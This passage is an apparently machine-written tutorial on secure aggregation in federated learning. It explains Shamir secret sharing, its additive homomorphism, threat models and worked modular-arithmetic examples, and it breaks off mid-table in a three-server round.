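# Secure aggregation with Shamir secret sharing in federated learning

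## Federated learning and the problem of summing private updates

Secure aggregation protocols let a server compute the sum of many parties' numbers without learning any party's number. One of their main uses is federated learning, which trains a single machine-learning model on data that never leave the phones, hospitals or companies that hold them. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model back to the server, which adds them together. Those changes can still reveal information about the data, so the server should see only their sum. Shamir secret sharing, a method from 1979, is a standard tool for achieving this. It splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about the number unless enough of them are combined.

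### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its basic algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type and photograph is good training data for keyboards and photo apps, but much of it is private. A *client* is a device or, in other settings, an institution such as a hospital, that trains on its own data and contributes to the shared model. Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps.

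1. The server picks N clients at random and sends each of them the current model, which is a long vector of parameters $w$.
2. Client $i$ trains the model on its own $m_i$ examples. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (how the error changes as each parameter changes), moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. It may pass over its data several times.
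3. The client ends up with new parameters $w_i$ and sends the server its *update*, the difference $x_i = w_i - w$.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result, the *global update*, to the model:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{m_1 x_1 + \dots + m_N x_N}{m_1 + \dots + m_N}$$

McMahan and colleagues write the last step as an average of the clients' finished models. The two forms are equivalent because the weights add up to one.

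Averaging two neural networks can produce a good or a bad model, depending on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 examples each. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this second condition because it sends every client the same model at the start of each round.

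Letting clients take many training steps between rounds reduces communication, the scarce resource on phones. With this approach, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with FederatedSGD, a simpler variant in which each client computes and sends one gradient per round. FederatedSGD still matters for privacy because research on attacks often assumes it.

The server can compute this formula without seeing any individual $x_i$. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) built on this observation in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* and explained how to get the weighted average from plain addition. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and appends that number as an extra entry. The server adds the resulting vectors and divides the other entries of the total by the last one. For example, if a client with 10 examples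 has a 2 at some position in its update, and a client with 30 examples has a 6 at the same position, they contribute 20 and 180 there, along with the counts 10 and 30. The totals are 200 and 40, so the weighted average is 5. A protocol that can add vectors privately can therefore also run federated averaging.

### What an update can reveal

The simplest leak can be read directly from a user's update. A model that predicts the next word usually has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and that parameter gets a non-zero gradient only if the word occurs in the training text. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that anyone who sees which of these entries are non-zero can identify the words the user has recently typed. McMahan and colleagues had already mentioned a similar case in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning.

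Recent attacks rebuild the training examples themselves. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) exploit neurons in a network's first layer that respond to only one example in a batch. The gradient for such a neuron is a scaled copy of that example. From a single gradient, and without tampering with the model, they recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 94.7% in batches of 128. These results come from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and one gradient step. The recovery rate dropped to about 17% at a batch size of 256, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was below half at 64. Extending the attack to federated averaging, which uses many local steps, remains future work.

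Text is harder to rebuild because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot gradually adjust a guess towards the right one. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, get around this by working with the vectors that represent words inside the model. The gradient of a transformer's attention layer confines those vectors to a small subspace, which narrows down what the client's text could be. They tested Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google, and measured success by ROUGE-1, which scores the single-word overlap between the reconstruction and the original. The score stayed above 70% even when they added modest random noise to the gradients as a defence. On EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model of a different type, it was 60% for batches of up to 16 sequences.

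However, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found evidence against this risk in practice. They studied the classic kind of attack, which searches for an image whose gradient matches the one the client sent. They first strengthened the attack so that a failure would be informative, then tested it on modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern configurations, even when the client trains on one image at a time. The attack succeeded against only one detector, and only when clients trained that detector in an unusual mode.

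These findings conflict less than they seem to. Valadi and colleagues did not study text, and they leave out two kinds of attack: those that solve for the data directly, like Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's, and those that use a learned model of what the data look like. A well-built vision system is probably a good deal safer than the early demonstrations suggested. But that conclusion covers only known attacks on particular architectures, so it is of little use to an operator who has to promise patients confidentiality.

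Regulators also see a privacy risk in sharing model updates. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the pilot went no further. Swedish regulators have since become more open to the technology, provided that the risks are properly assessed. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, likewise advises against assuming that the data clients exchange are anonymous.

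### Secure aggregation and the parties it guards against

From here on, *secure aggregation* means a protocol that reveals the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. In the keyboard example, the server could learn that somebody in the round typed a certain word, but not who. Hiding the individual updates is the first step, but the sum can also leak private data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports a client that recovers exact training sentences from aggregate gradients.

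Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, in their 2023 survey *SoK*, trace the term "secure aggregation" back to work on wireless sensor networks around 2003. They also list ways to sum updates privately with little or no cryptography. Clients can add random noise to their updates, which reduces accuracy. The server can compute the sum in an isolated part of its processor, which requires trust in the hardware. Clients can send their contributions in pieces through anonymous channels, which phones rarely have. Cryptographic protocols avoid these drawbacks but require more computation and messages.

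The security of such a protocol depends on how the other parties behave. A *curious server*, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. This is a reasonable model of a company that runs the software as published but whose logs an employee or intruder might read later. A *malicious server* may depart from the protocol in any way. It can send different messages to different clients, or claim that a client has dropped out when it has not. It can also tamper with the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Kalikman and colleagues describe this strategy as stronger than passive observation but detectable if clients can inspect the model. Clients can also be curious or malicious.

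*Collusion* is the pooling of information by several parties, typically the server and some of the clients. If the server colludes with all clients but one, the colluders can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the last client's update. No cryptographic protocol can prevent this while still delivering the sum. The usual security definition, which Mansouri and colleagues call aggregator obliviousness, therefore allows a curious server and its colluding clients to learn the sum of the honest clients' updates, but nothing else about those updates.

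Bonawitz and colleagues use simulation, a standard proof technique, to show that colluders learn only the sum of the other clients' updates. They describe an algorithm that takes only the colluders' own inputs and that sum, and produces a fake record of everything the colluders would have seen during the protocol. No feasible computation can distinguish the fake record from a real one. The colluders could therefore have made up equivalent messages themselves, so the real messages gave them no useful information beyond the sum.

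The last complication is *dropout*, when a client or another party that the protocol relies on stops responding during a round. Dropout is routine on phones because batteries run down and connections fail. Bonawitz and colleagues treat the set of clients that will finish a round as unpredictable.

Dropout and collusion place conflicting requirements on a protocol. If the server needs every party's help to finish the sum, one device with a flat battery can make the round fail. Requiring only one party's help avoids this, but then the server can cheat by colluding with any single party. Shamir's scheme lets the designer choose how many parties must help, anywhere between these extremes.

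### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The scheme works in the *field modulo p*, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. Addition and multiplication in this field give the remainder after dividing the ordinary result by p. If p = 97, then 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 leaves a remainder of 13. Negative numbers wrap around in the same way, so −2 is 95.

Arithmetic modulo p has no fractions, so dividing by 2 means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 2. Modulo 97, the inverse of 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. So 3/2 is 3 × 49 = 147, which leaves 50. This is correct because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves 3. When p is prime, every number except 0 has an inverse. This fails for other moduli. Modulo 96, for example, any multiple of 2 leaves an even remainder, so 2 has no inverse. Shamir's scheme has to divide, so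 it needs a prime modulus (or some other field).

Model updates consist of decimal fractions, so clients first scale and round each entry to a whole number. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding reduces accuracy by almost nothing if the prime p is large enough, for instance above $2^{32}$. The prime must also be larger than any possible sum, or the total will wrap around and be wrong. For example, if 1,024 clients each contribute a number between 0 and 65,535, the sum can reach 67,107,840, so p must be larger than that.

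### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle from a mathematics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's solution gives each scientist a single number.

The owner of a secret number $s$ wants to split it into n *shares*, one for each of n *share-holders*, so that any t of them can recover the secret and t − 1 of them learn nothing. The number t is the *threshold*. (Shamir writes k for it.) The owner picks a prime p larger than both $s$ and n, draws t − 1 numbers $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ at random from 0 to p − 1, and forms the polynomial

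$$q(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_{t-1} x^{t-1} \pmod p$$

The secret $s$ is the constant term of $q$, so $q(0) = s$. Share-holder $i$ receives $q(i)$, for $i$ from 1 to $n$, and nobody receives $q(0)$.

Recovery works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. If two different polynomials of this degree agreed at t points, their difference would have t zeros, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most t − 1 has at most t − 1 zeros. This also holds modulo a prime.

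To find the secret there is no need to work out the whole polynomial. Let $T$ be any set of t share-holders who respond. Lagrange interpolation, a classical formula for the curve through given points, gives its value at 0 directly:

$$s = q(0) = \sum_{i \in T} q(i) \prod_{\substack{j \in T \\ j \neq i}} \frac{j}{j - i} \pmod p$$

The formula multiplies each share by a coefficient and adds the results. The coefficients come from helper polynomials. For each $i$ in $T$, the helper polynomial equals 1 at $i$ and 0 at all the other points of $T$. Multiplying each helper polynomial by its share $q(i)$ and adding them gives a polynomial that passes through all $t$ points, so it must be $q$. The product in the formula is the value of the $i$-th helper polynomial at 0. It depends only on which share-holders responded, not on their shares, so anyone can compute the coefficients in advance.

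If t − 1 share-holders pool their shares, they know t − 1 points on the curve, one too few to determine it. Any guess $s'$ for the secret supplies the missing point, $q(0) = s'$, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1 passes through the resulting t points. Each of the p candidate secrets therefore fits the known shares in exactly one way. Since the owner drew the coefficients uniformly at random, none of these p polynomials was a likelier choice than any other, so the shares give no reason to prefer one secret to another. If the share-holders already had some idea of the secret, for example that small values are likelier than large ones, the pooled shares don't change it. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* gives an equivalent formulation, that any t − 1 shares are uniformly random numbers, whatever the secret is.

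This secrecy is stronger than what encryption normally offers. Most encryption is safe because breaking it would take too long, but here even unlimited computing power would not help an attacker.

The argument depends on drawing every coefficient from the full range, including zero. Requiring a non-zero leading coefficient, so that the degree is exactly t − 1, would rule out one polynomial and with it one candidate secret. The definition in Purdue University's *Shamir Secret Sharing (Security)* avoids this problem by requiring only that the polynomial have degree less than t.

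With a threshold of t, up to t − 1 of the n share-holders can collude without learning anything about the secret, and up to n − t can drop out without blocking recovery. Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1 as a balanced choice. The owner can then lose t − 1 shares and still recover the secret from the remaining t, while a thief who steals t − 1 of those t shares learns nothing about the secret.

A share is no longer than the secret, and Shamir suggests cutting long data into blocks and sharing each block separately. For a model update, that means one polynomial per entry, each with fresh random coefficients, so every share-holder receives a vector as long as the update. Share-holders can add their shares of different secrets to obtain shares of the sum, which makes the scheme suitable for aggregation and not just for storing keys.

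### A worked sharing

Take p = 97, t = 2 and n = 3, with the secret 5. Since t − 1 = 1, the owner draws one random coefficient, say 30, and the polynomial is the line $q(x) = 5 + 30x$. The three shares are

- $q(1) = 35$
- $q(2) = 65$
- $q(3) = 95$

If share-holder 2 drops out, share-holders 1 and 3 can still recover the secret. The coefficient for share 1 is 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2, which is 50 modulo 97. The coefficient for share 3 is 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2, which is 48 modulo 97. Multiplying each share by its coefficient and adding the results gives 35 × 50 + 95 × 48 = 6,310. The remainder after dividing by 97 is 5, which is the secret. The calculation is easier with share-holders 1 and 2, because the coefficients are 2 and −1, and 2 × 35 − 65 = 5.

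Share-holder 2 alone knows only that the line passes through 65 at x = 2, so that $s + 2a = 65$ modulo 97, where $a$ is the unknown coefficient. For any candidate $s$ there is exactly one $a$ that satisfies this, namely $(65 - s) \times 49$ modulo 97. A few of the 97 possibilities:

| Candidate secret | Coefficient that fits | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 + 162 = 162, remainder 65 |
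| 5 | 30 | 5 + 60 = 65 |
| 6 | 78 | 6 + 156 = 162, remainder 65 |
| 65 | 0 | 65 + 0 = 65 |
| 96 | 33 | 96 + 66 = 162, remainder 65 |

The owner was as likely to draw 81, 78, 0 or 33 as 30, so the true secret does not stand out.

The same example shows why the scheme uses remainders instead of ordinary whole numbers. With whole numbers, share-holder 2 could infer from $s + 2a = 65$ that the secret is odd, because $2a$ is always even. If the coefficient could not be negative, share-holder 2 would also know that the secret is at most 65. Modulo 97, $s + 2a$ could also be 162, which leaves the same remainder as 65, so even secrets fit as well as odd ones, and large secrets fit as well as small ones.

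## How Shamir shares are added and scaled

Suppose Alice and Bob each split a secret number among the same n share-holders with Shamir's scheme. Some of the share-holders want to know the sum of the two numbers while learning as little else as possible. In Benaloh's solution (*Secret Sharing Homomorphisms*, 1987), each share-holder adds its two shares and releases only the result. These results are shares of the sum, so any t of them can be used to recover it, and nobody has to recover Alice's or Bob's number.

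Shamir's scheme is *additively homomorphic*, which means that the sum of shares of several secrets is a share of the sum of those secrets. In federated learning, the secrets are the entries of the clients' updates, so share-holders can add up updates they cannot read.

### Why the shares add up

Call the secrets $A$ and $B$, and let the two polynomials be $q_A$, with random coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$, and $q_B$, with random coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_{t-1}$. Adding them term by term gives

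$$q_A(x) + q_B(x) = (A + B) + (a_1 + b_1)x + \dots + (a_{t-1} + b_{t-1})x^{t-1} \pmod p$$

The sum $q_A + q_B$ is again a polynomial of degree at most t − 1, and its constant term is $A + B$. Its value at $i$ is $q_A(i) + q_B(i)$, which share-holder $i$ gets by adding its two shares. Any t of the summed shares therefore determine the polynomial, and its value at 0 is the sum of the secrets. The leading coefficients may cancel, which lowers the degree, but interpolation from t points still works.

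*Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) derives the same property from the recovery formula. The interpolation coefficients do not depend on the shares, so adding the shares of two secrets and interpolating once gives the same number as interpolating each set separately and adding the two secrets.

The sum's polynomial is also random. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, note that only one of the two original polynomials needs to be random for this. Adding any fixed number to a uniformly random number modulo p gives another uniformly random number. One client that draws its coefficients correctly is therefore enough, even if all the others use a broken random number generator, though those others put their own secrets at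 risk.

Addition works the same way with N clients as with two, and with vectors as with single numbers. Each share-holder adds the N vectors it receives, without exchanging messages with the other share-holders. Its result is one vector as long as a single update, however many clients took part.

### Scaling and weighted sums

Multiplying a polynomial by a constant $c$ multiplies every coefficient by $c$:

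$$c \cdot q(x) = cs + c a_1 x + \dots + c a_{t-1} x^{t-1} \pmod p$$

Multiplying the polynomial by a constant $c$ does not raise its degree, and the constant term becomes $cs$. Share-holder $i$ can therefore get a share of $cs$ by multiplying its share of $s$ by $c$. The constant has to be public because every share-holder must use the same one. Combining addition and scaling gives a share of any weighted sum $c_1 s_1 + \dots + c_N s_N$, again without communication. Subtraction is the special case where a weight is −1.

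In federated averaging, each client can multiply its update by its number of training examples before sharing it, as in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol. This keeps the number of examples private. If those numbers are public, the share-holders can do the multiplication instead.

The weights should be whole numbers, because division works differently in modular arithmetic. Halving the secret 5 modulo 97 gives 51, not 2.5. The server must therefore recover the weighted sum first and then divide it by the total weight using ordinary arithmetic. The prime must also be larger than the weighted sum, which can be far larger than the unweighted sum.

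### A worked sum with three clients

The earlier example shared the secret 5 using the polynomial 5 + 30x, with p = 97, t = 2 and n = 3. Two more clients now join, with secrets 12 and 20. Each client sends one share to each of the three share-holders, who add the shares they receive. All numbers in the table are modulo 97.

| | Secret | Polynomial | Share-holder 1 | Share-holder 2 | Share-holder 3 |
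|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 5 + 30x | 35 | 65 | 95 |
| Client 2 | 12 | 12 + 50x | 62 | 15 | 65 |
| Client 3 | 20 | 20 + 11x | 31 | 42 | 53 |
| Sum | 37 | 37 + 91x | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| Sum with weights 1, 2, 1 | 49 | 49 + 44x | 93 | 40 | 84 |

Any two of the summed shares recover 37:

- Share-holders 1 and 2 have the coefficients 2 and −1, and 2 × 31 − 25 = 37.
- Share-holders 1 and 3 have the coefficients 50 and 48. The total is 50 × 31 + 48 × 19 = 2,462, which leaves a remainder of 37.
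- Share-holders 2 and 3 have the coefficients 3 and −2, and 3 × 25 − 2 × 19 = 37.

For the weighted sum, each share-holder doubles its share from client 2 before adding. Share-holder 1 gets 35 + 124 + 31 = 190, which is 93 modulo 97. Share-holders 1 and 2 then combine their sums, 93 and 40, to get 2 × 93 − 40 = 146, which is 49 modulo 97. This matches the true weighted sum, 5 + 24 + 20 = 49. With weights 1, 2 and 4, the true sum would be 109, but the share-holders would recover 12 because the prime 97 is too small to represent 109.

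### What everyone has to agree on

The proof assumes that all clients use the same field and evaluation points, and that every share-holder adds shares from the same clients. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the result is an incorrect number that looks as plausible as the correct one.

Suppose client 2 computes its shares modulo 101 while everyone else works modulo 97. Its shares are then 62, 11 and 61, and the three pairs of share-holders recover 41, 39 and 33 instead of 37. Client 2's shares wrap around at 101 instead of 97, so the sums no longer lie on a line.

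In federated learning, a client with a slow connection might prefer to send coarser numbers than a client with a fast one. Meel, Ulukus and Tamo (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization*, point out that Shamir's scheme cannot easily accommodate this, because the secret and the coefficients for sharing and recovery must all come from one field. An earlier workaround split the updates into segments and summed each segment within groups of clients that used the same precision. This reveals partial sums to the server, so if all but one client in a group drop out, the server sees the remaining client's segment.

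Meel and colleagues use a different threshold scheme, whose coefficients are whole numbers and do not depend on the precision of the secret. Clients scale their updates to fractions between 0 and 1 and add them modulo 1, and each client chooses how many levels to round to. The drawback of this flexibility is that each share has two parts, which makes it about twice as long as the data. The reciprocals of the clients' numbers of levels must also add up to less than 1, so 100 clients with equal precision need more than 100 levels each.

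Evaluation points are easier to standardise, since the clients only have to number the share-holders the same way. If client 2 swaps share-holders 1 and 2, the summed shares become 81, 72 and 19. Share-holders 1 and 2 then recover 90, while share-holders 1 and 3 recover 15.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because messages get lost. If client 3's share never reaches share-holder 3, that share-holder's total is 63 instead of 19. Share-holders 1 and 2 together still recover 37, the sum of all three secrets. Share-holders 1 and 3 together get 15, which is neither that sum nor 17, the sum without client 3.

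Protocols therefore need an explicit check. IETF's *DAP* (2026), a draft internet standard for collecting statistics from many devices, uses two servers called the Leader and the Helper. Each server adds up its shares of the devices' reports, and the party that wants the statistics needs both totals. Before releasing its total, the Helper compares its report count and batch checksum with the Leader's. If either differs, the Helper must stop with a `batchMismatch` error. The Leader must also finish any additions in progress before requesting the Helper's total, because a difference in timing could otherwise cause a mismatch between two honest servers.

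### What the summed shares reveal

So far the argument shows only that the recovered sum is correct. To recover it, share-holders have to release their summed shares, which depend on the individual secrets. In the example, a curious share-holder 2 knows its three individual shares, 65, 15 and 42. Once the others publish their summed shares, it also knows 31 and 19. Benaloh asked whether these values together could reveal more than the sum of the secrets.

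The question takes two definitions to state precisely. For any set $I$ of t share-holders, let $F_I$ be the function that recovers a secret from their shares. A threshold scheme is *homomorphic* for an operation $\oplus$ on secrets and an operation $\otimes$ on shares if, for every such set,

$$F_I(u_1, \dots, u_t) \oplus F_I(v_1, \dots, v_t) = F_I(u_1 \otimes v_1, \dots, u_t \otimes v_t)$$

For Shamir's scheme, both operations are addition modulo p. This definition covers correctness and leaves privacy open.

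Benaloh calls a scheme *composite* if it also keeps the individual secrets hidden. Suppose every share-holder publishes its combined share, and t − 1 conspirators among them pool all their individual shares. For each client's secret, the conspirators must then assign every possible value exactly the same probability as if they had learned only the combined secret. They may already suspect that a client's number is small, and the combined secret may strengthen that suspicion, but the shares must add nothing further.

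Theorem 1 of the paper connects the two definitions. If the set of possible secrets and the set of possible shares are finite and equally large, every homomorphic threshold scheme is also composite. Benaloh called this "somewhat surprising" and sketched a proof for two secrets $A$ and $B$:

1. Let t − 1 share-holders conspire and pool their shares of both secrets. By the definition of a threshold scheme, these shares tell them nothing about $A$ or $B$.
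2. The conspirators can add their own shares, so they already know t − 1 of the summed shares.
3. They also know the sum $A + B$, since the whole point is to publish it.
4. With t − 1 summed shares fixed, each possible value of one more share leads to some value of the sum. Every value of the sum has to be reachable, or else the t − 1 shares would have ruled some out. Since there are as many possible shares as possible sums, each sum must come from exactly one share.
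5. The conspirators can therefore work out every other summed share from the sum and their own numbers. When the remaining share-holders publish, the conspirators learn nothing new.

In Shamir's scheme, secrets and shares can each be any number from 0 to p − 1, so the theorem applies. The fourth step also follows directly, because the t − 1 summed shares and the value at 0 give t points, which determine the whole polynomial.

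In the example, share-holder 2's own total is 25 and the published sum is 37, so the line falls by 12 over two steps, or 6 per step. Share-holder 2 could therefore have calculated the other summed shares, 31 and 19, before seeing them. There are 97² = 9,409 ways to choose three secrets that add up to 37, and for each of them, exactly one set of coefficients fits everything share-holder 2 has seen. For instance, the secrets could be 0, 0 and 37, with the coefficients 81, 56 and 51.

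The equal sizes matter because a share longer than the secret has room for extra information. A summed share could then depend on the individual secrets, not only on their sum. Benaloh adds that a weaker but more cumbersome condition would also work.

The theorem holds however much computing power the colluding share-holders have, but only if there are fewer than t of them. If t share-holders combine their individual shares, they can recover each client's secret. The theorem also doesn't protect against what the sum itself reveals. If ten people each hold a 0 or a 1 and the sum is ten, anyone who sees the sum knows that each person holds a 1.

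### Counting votes

Benaloh came to the problem through his work on elections. His earlier scheme with Michael Fischer let voters verify the tally, but the government running the election could see every vote. Benaloh and Moti Yung then divided the government's role among several *tellers*, all of whom would have to conspire to break a voter's privacy. But if a single teller failed to finish, the election would have no result.

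In a vote using Shamir's scheme, each voter picks 1 for yes or 0 for no and sends one share of that number to each of the n tellers. Each teller adds the shares it receives and announces the total. Any t of these totals give the number of yes votes, so up to n − t tellers can fail. A group of fewer than t tellers cannot learn more about an honest person's vote than the tally implies, even if they conspire with other voters. Voters must also prove that their shares are consistent and that they voted 0 or 1, since otherwise one voter could submit 50 and add 50 yes votes to the count.

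In Benaloh's election, voters publish their shares in encrypted form so that others can check them. The election's privacy therefore depends on the encryption remaining unbroken, whereas the sharing scheme on its own does not rely on encryption for privacy.

Secure aggregation in federated learning has the same structure as a referendum counted with Shamir shares. Clients are the voters, share-holders are the tellers, and each entry of a model update is a separate ballot. The main difference is that a referendum has one question, while a model update can have millions of entries.

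### Why products are harder

Share-holders can also multiply their shares of two secrets. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ have degree t − 1, their product has constant term $A \cdot B$ but degree 2t − 2, so recovering $A \cdot B$ takes 2t − 1 shares instead of t.

In the example, the first two clients' secrets are 5 and 12, and the product polynomial is

$$(5 + 30x)(12 + 50x) = 60 + 28x + 45x^2 \pmod{97}$$

The share-holders' products are 36, 5 and 64. If share-holders 1 and 2 treated their products as points on a line, they would get 2 × 36 − 5 = 67, which is wrong. Combining all three products with the coefficients 3, −3 and 1 gives 108 − 15 + 64 = 157, which reduces to the correct answer, 60, modulo 97. The scheme now needs all three share-holders, whereas before the multiplication it needed only two. Multiplying by the third secret as well would require four shares, and only three exist.

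According to *Foundations of Homomorphic Secret Sharing* (Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, 2018), share-holders can multiply d secrets without talking to each other or relying on unproven hardness assumptions only if their number, n, exceeds d times the number of colluders. With a threshold of t, that means n > d(t − 1). Shamir's balanced choice, n = 2t − 1, is just enough for a single product if nobody drops out.

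A second problem, which Ben-Or and colleagues identified, is that the product polynomial is not fully random. It always splits into two factors of lower degree, while a randomly drawn polynomial might not split at all. Publishing all the product polynomial's values could therefore reveal more than the product of the secrets.

A step now called *degree reduction* solves both problems. First, each share-holder contributes a random polynomial of degree 2t − 2 with constant term 0. Adding these to the product polynomial randomises every coefficient except the constant term, which stays the same. The share-holders then cut off every term above $x^{t-1}$. They can do this without seeing the polynomial, because each value of the shortened polynomial is a fixed weighted sum of the values of the long one, and weighted sums are easy to compute on shares. If we leave out the random polynomials for simplicity,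 the example's 60 + 28x + 45x² becomes 60 + 28x. The new shares are 88, 19 and 47, and any two of them recover 60.

Reducing the degree requires every share-holder to send shares of its own value to all the others. Using this step, Ben-Or and colleagues showed that share-holders who follow the protocol can compute any function privately as long as fewer than half of them collude. Weighted sums don't have this limit and work with any threshold up to n. The share-holders can also multiply several times before reducing the degree, provided that it stays below n.

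In the same year, Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached nearly the same results in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*. They credit Benaloh with noticing how useful the additive property is. They work with bits, so adding shares computes XOR (1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1) and multiplying them computes AND (1 if both are 1). To lower the polynomial's degree after a multiplication, the participants jointly create a random bit that none of them knows and share it twice, once with a high-degree polynomial and once with a low-degree one. They add the high-degree sharing to the product and reveal the result, which shows only whether the product equals the random bit. If it does, they continue with the low-degree sharing of the random bit, and if not, they flip that bit first.

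Benaloh suggested a way to compute a product of secrets without multiplying shares. Each owner shares the discrete logarithm of its secret (the power to which a fixed number must be raised to give the secret), and adding these shares gives shares of the logarithm of the product. This works only when discrete logarithms are easy to compute, and the owners have to decide in advance that they want a product.

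Federated averaging avoids this because it needs only a weighted sum, but some variants need more. In sign-based training, each device sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient, and the majority decides the direction of the update. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, note that reconstructing the sum of the signs would reveal the exact tally, for example seven to three, and not just the majority. They still add the shares to get shares of the tally, but then have to evaluate a polynomial on the tally that gives the majority.

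*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) hides the model from the clients as well. Small groups of clients compute the gradients on secret-shared data and secret-shared weights, so training consists largely of products. The paper describes degree reduction as a central bottleneck. The simplest method takes on the order of n² operations, and the usual faster method requires primes of a form that the system cannot use. After several optimisations, each user needs less than 350 milliseconds of computation per training iteration on the MNIST digits, a very small task, assuming that everyone follows the protocol.

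### Additive sharing, where every share counts

*Additive sharing* is simpler than Shamir's scheme and also has the additive property. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the version for two servers. The owner of a secret $x$ picks a random number $s_1$ for the first server and gives the second $s_2 = x - s_1$. Each share on its own is uniformly random, and the two add up to the secret. With $n$ share-holders, the owner draws $n - 1$ random shares and chooses the last so that all $n$ add up to $x$.

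For the three secrets in the example, the shares modulo 97 might be

- 41, 70 and 88 for the secret 5
- 3, 60 and 46 for the secret 12
- 77, 9 and 31 for the secret 20

The share-holders' totals are 24, 42 and 68, which add up to 134, or 37 modulo 97. If the third share-holder drops out, the other two totals add up to 66, which is consistent with every possible answer. Joo and colleagues likewise point out that protocols built on additive sharing cannot tolerate even one missing share.

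In return, additive sharing makes recovery plain addition, with no interpolation coefficients. Recovery needs no division, so the modulus need not be prime and can be a power of two, which suits computer hardware. All but one of the share-holders can collude without learning a secret. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) treats additive sharing as a threshold scheme whose threshold equals the number of parties, and uses it because it is linear and reduces communication. It is a sensible choice for two well-run servers in data centres but a poor one for phones.

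A protocol can also combine additive and Shamir sharing. *NFSA* (2026) puts a layer of additive sharing on top of Shamir's scheme, and the combination keeps the additive property of both. Shamir shares are also easy to convert into additive ones. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, each share-holder multiplies its share by its own interpolation coefficient. Share-holders 1 and 3 hold the summed shares 31 and 19 and have the coefficients 50 and 48, so modulo 97 they get 95 and 39, which add up to 37. However, the coefficients depend on who takes part. If share-holder 3 disappears after the conversion, share-holder 1 can't use its 95 and has to convert its original share again with share-holder 2.

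## One training round with several servers

The most direct way to use Shamir's scheme in federated learning is to distribute the shares among several servers. Each client splits its update into n shares and sends one to each of n servers. Each server adds the shares it receives, and any t servers can combine their totals to recover the sum of the updates. The servers need independent operators, because anyone who controls t of them can read every update.

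A round has six steps.

1. Each client trains the model, limits the entries of its update to an agreed range and converts them to whole numbers modulo p.
2. The client shares every entry with its own polynomial, which gives n vectors of shares, one for each server.
3. The client encrypts each vector for one server and sends it. Without encryption, anyone who intercepted t of the vectors could recover the update.
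4. The servers agree on a list of clients whose shares have arrived.
5. Each server adds up the vectors from the clients on the list.
6. Any t servers pass their totals to the party that should learn the result, which can be one of the servers or the clients themselves. That party interpolates each entry at 0 and converts it back to a decimal.

### From decimals to field elements and back

The conversion starts with *clipping*, in which the client replaces any entry above a limit c with c and any entry below −c with −c. In *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021), each client instead shrinks its whole update when the update's length exceeds a limit, which also bounds every entry.

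The client then multiplies each entry by a scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and takes the remainder modulo p. Positive numbers end up in the lower half of the field and negative numbers in the upper half. To decode a sum, the recipient leaves numbers below p/2 as they are, subtracts p from the larger ones, and then divides every number by the scale.

Suppose three clients have the values 0.25, −0.40 and 0.30 at the same position in their updates. With a scale of 100 and p = 10007, these become 25, 9967 and 30. The table shows what happens to them in a round with three servers and a threshold of 2.

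| | Value | Field element | Polynomial | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 + 4100x | 4125 | 8225 | 2318 |
| Client 2 | −0.40 | 9967 | 9967 + 7300x | 7260 | 4553 | 1846 |
| Client 3 | 0.30 | 30 | 30 + 2650x | 2680 | 5330 | 7980 |
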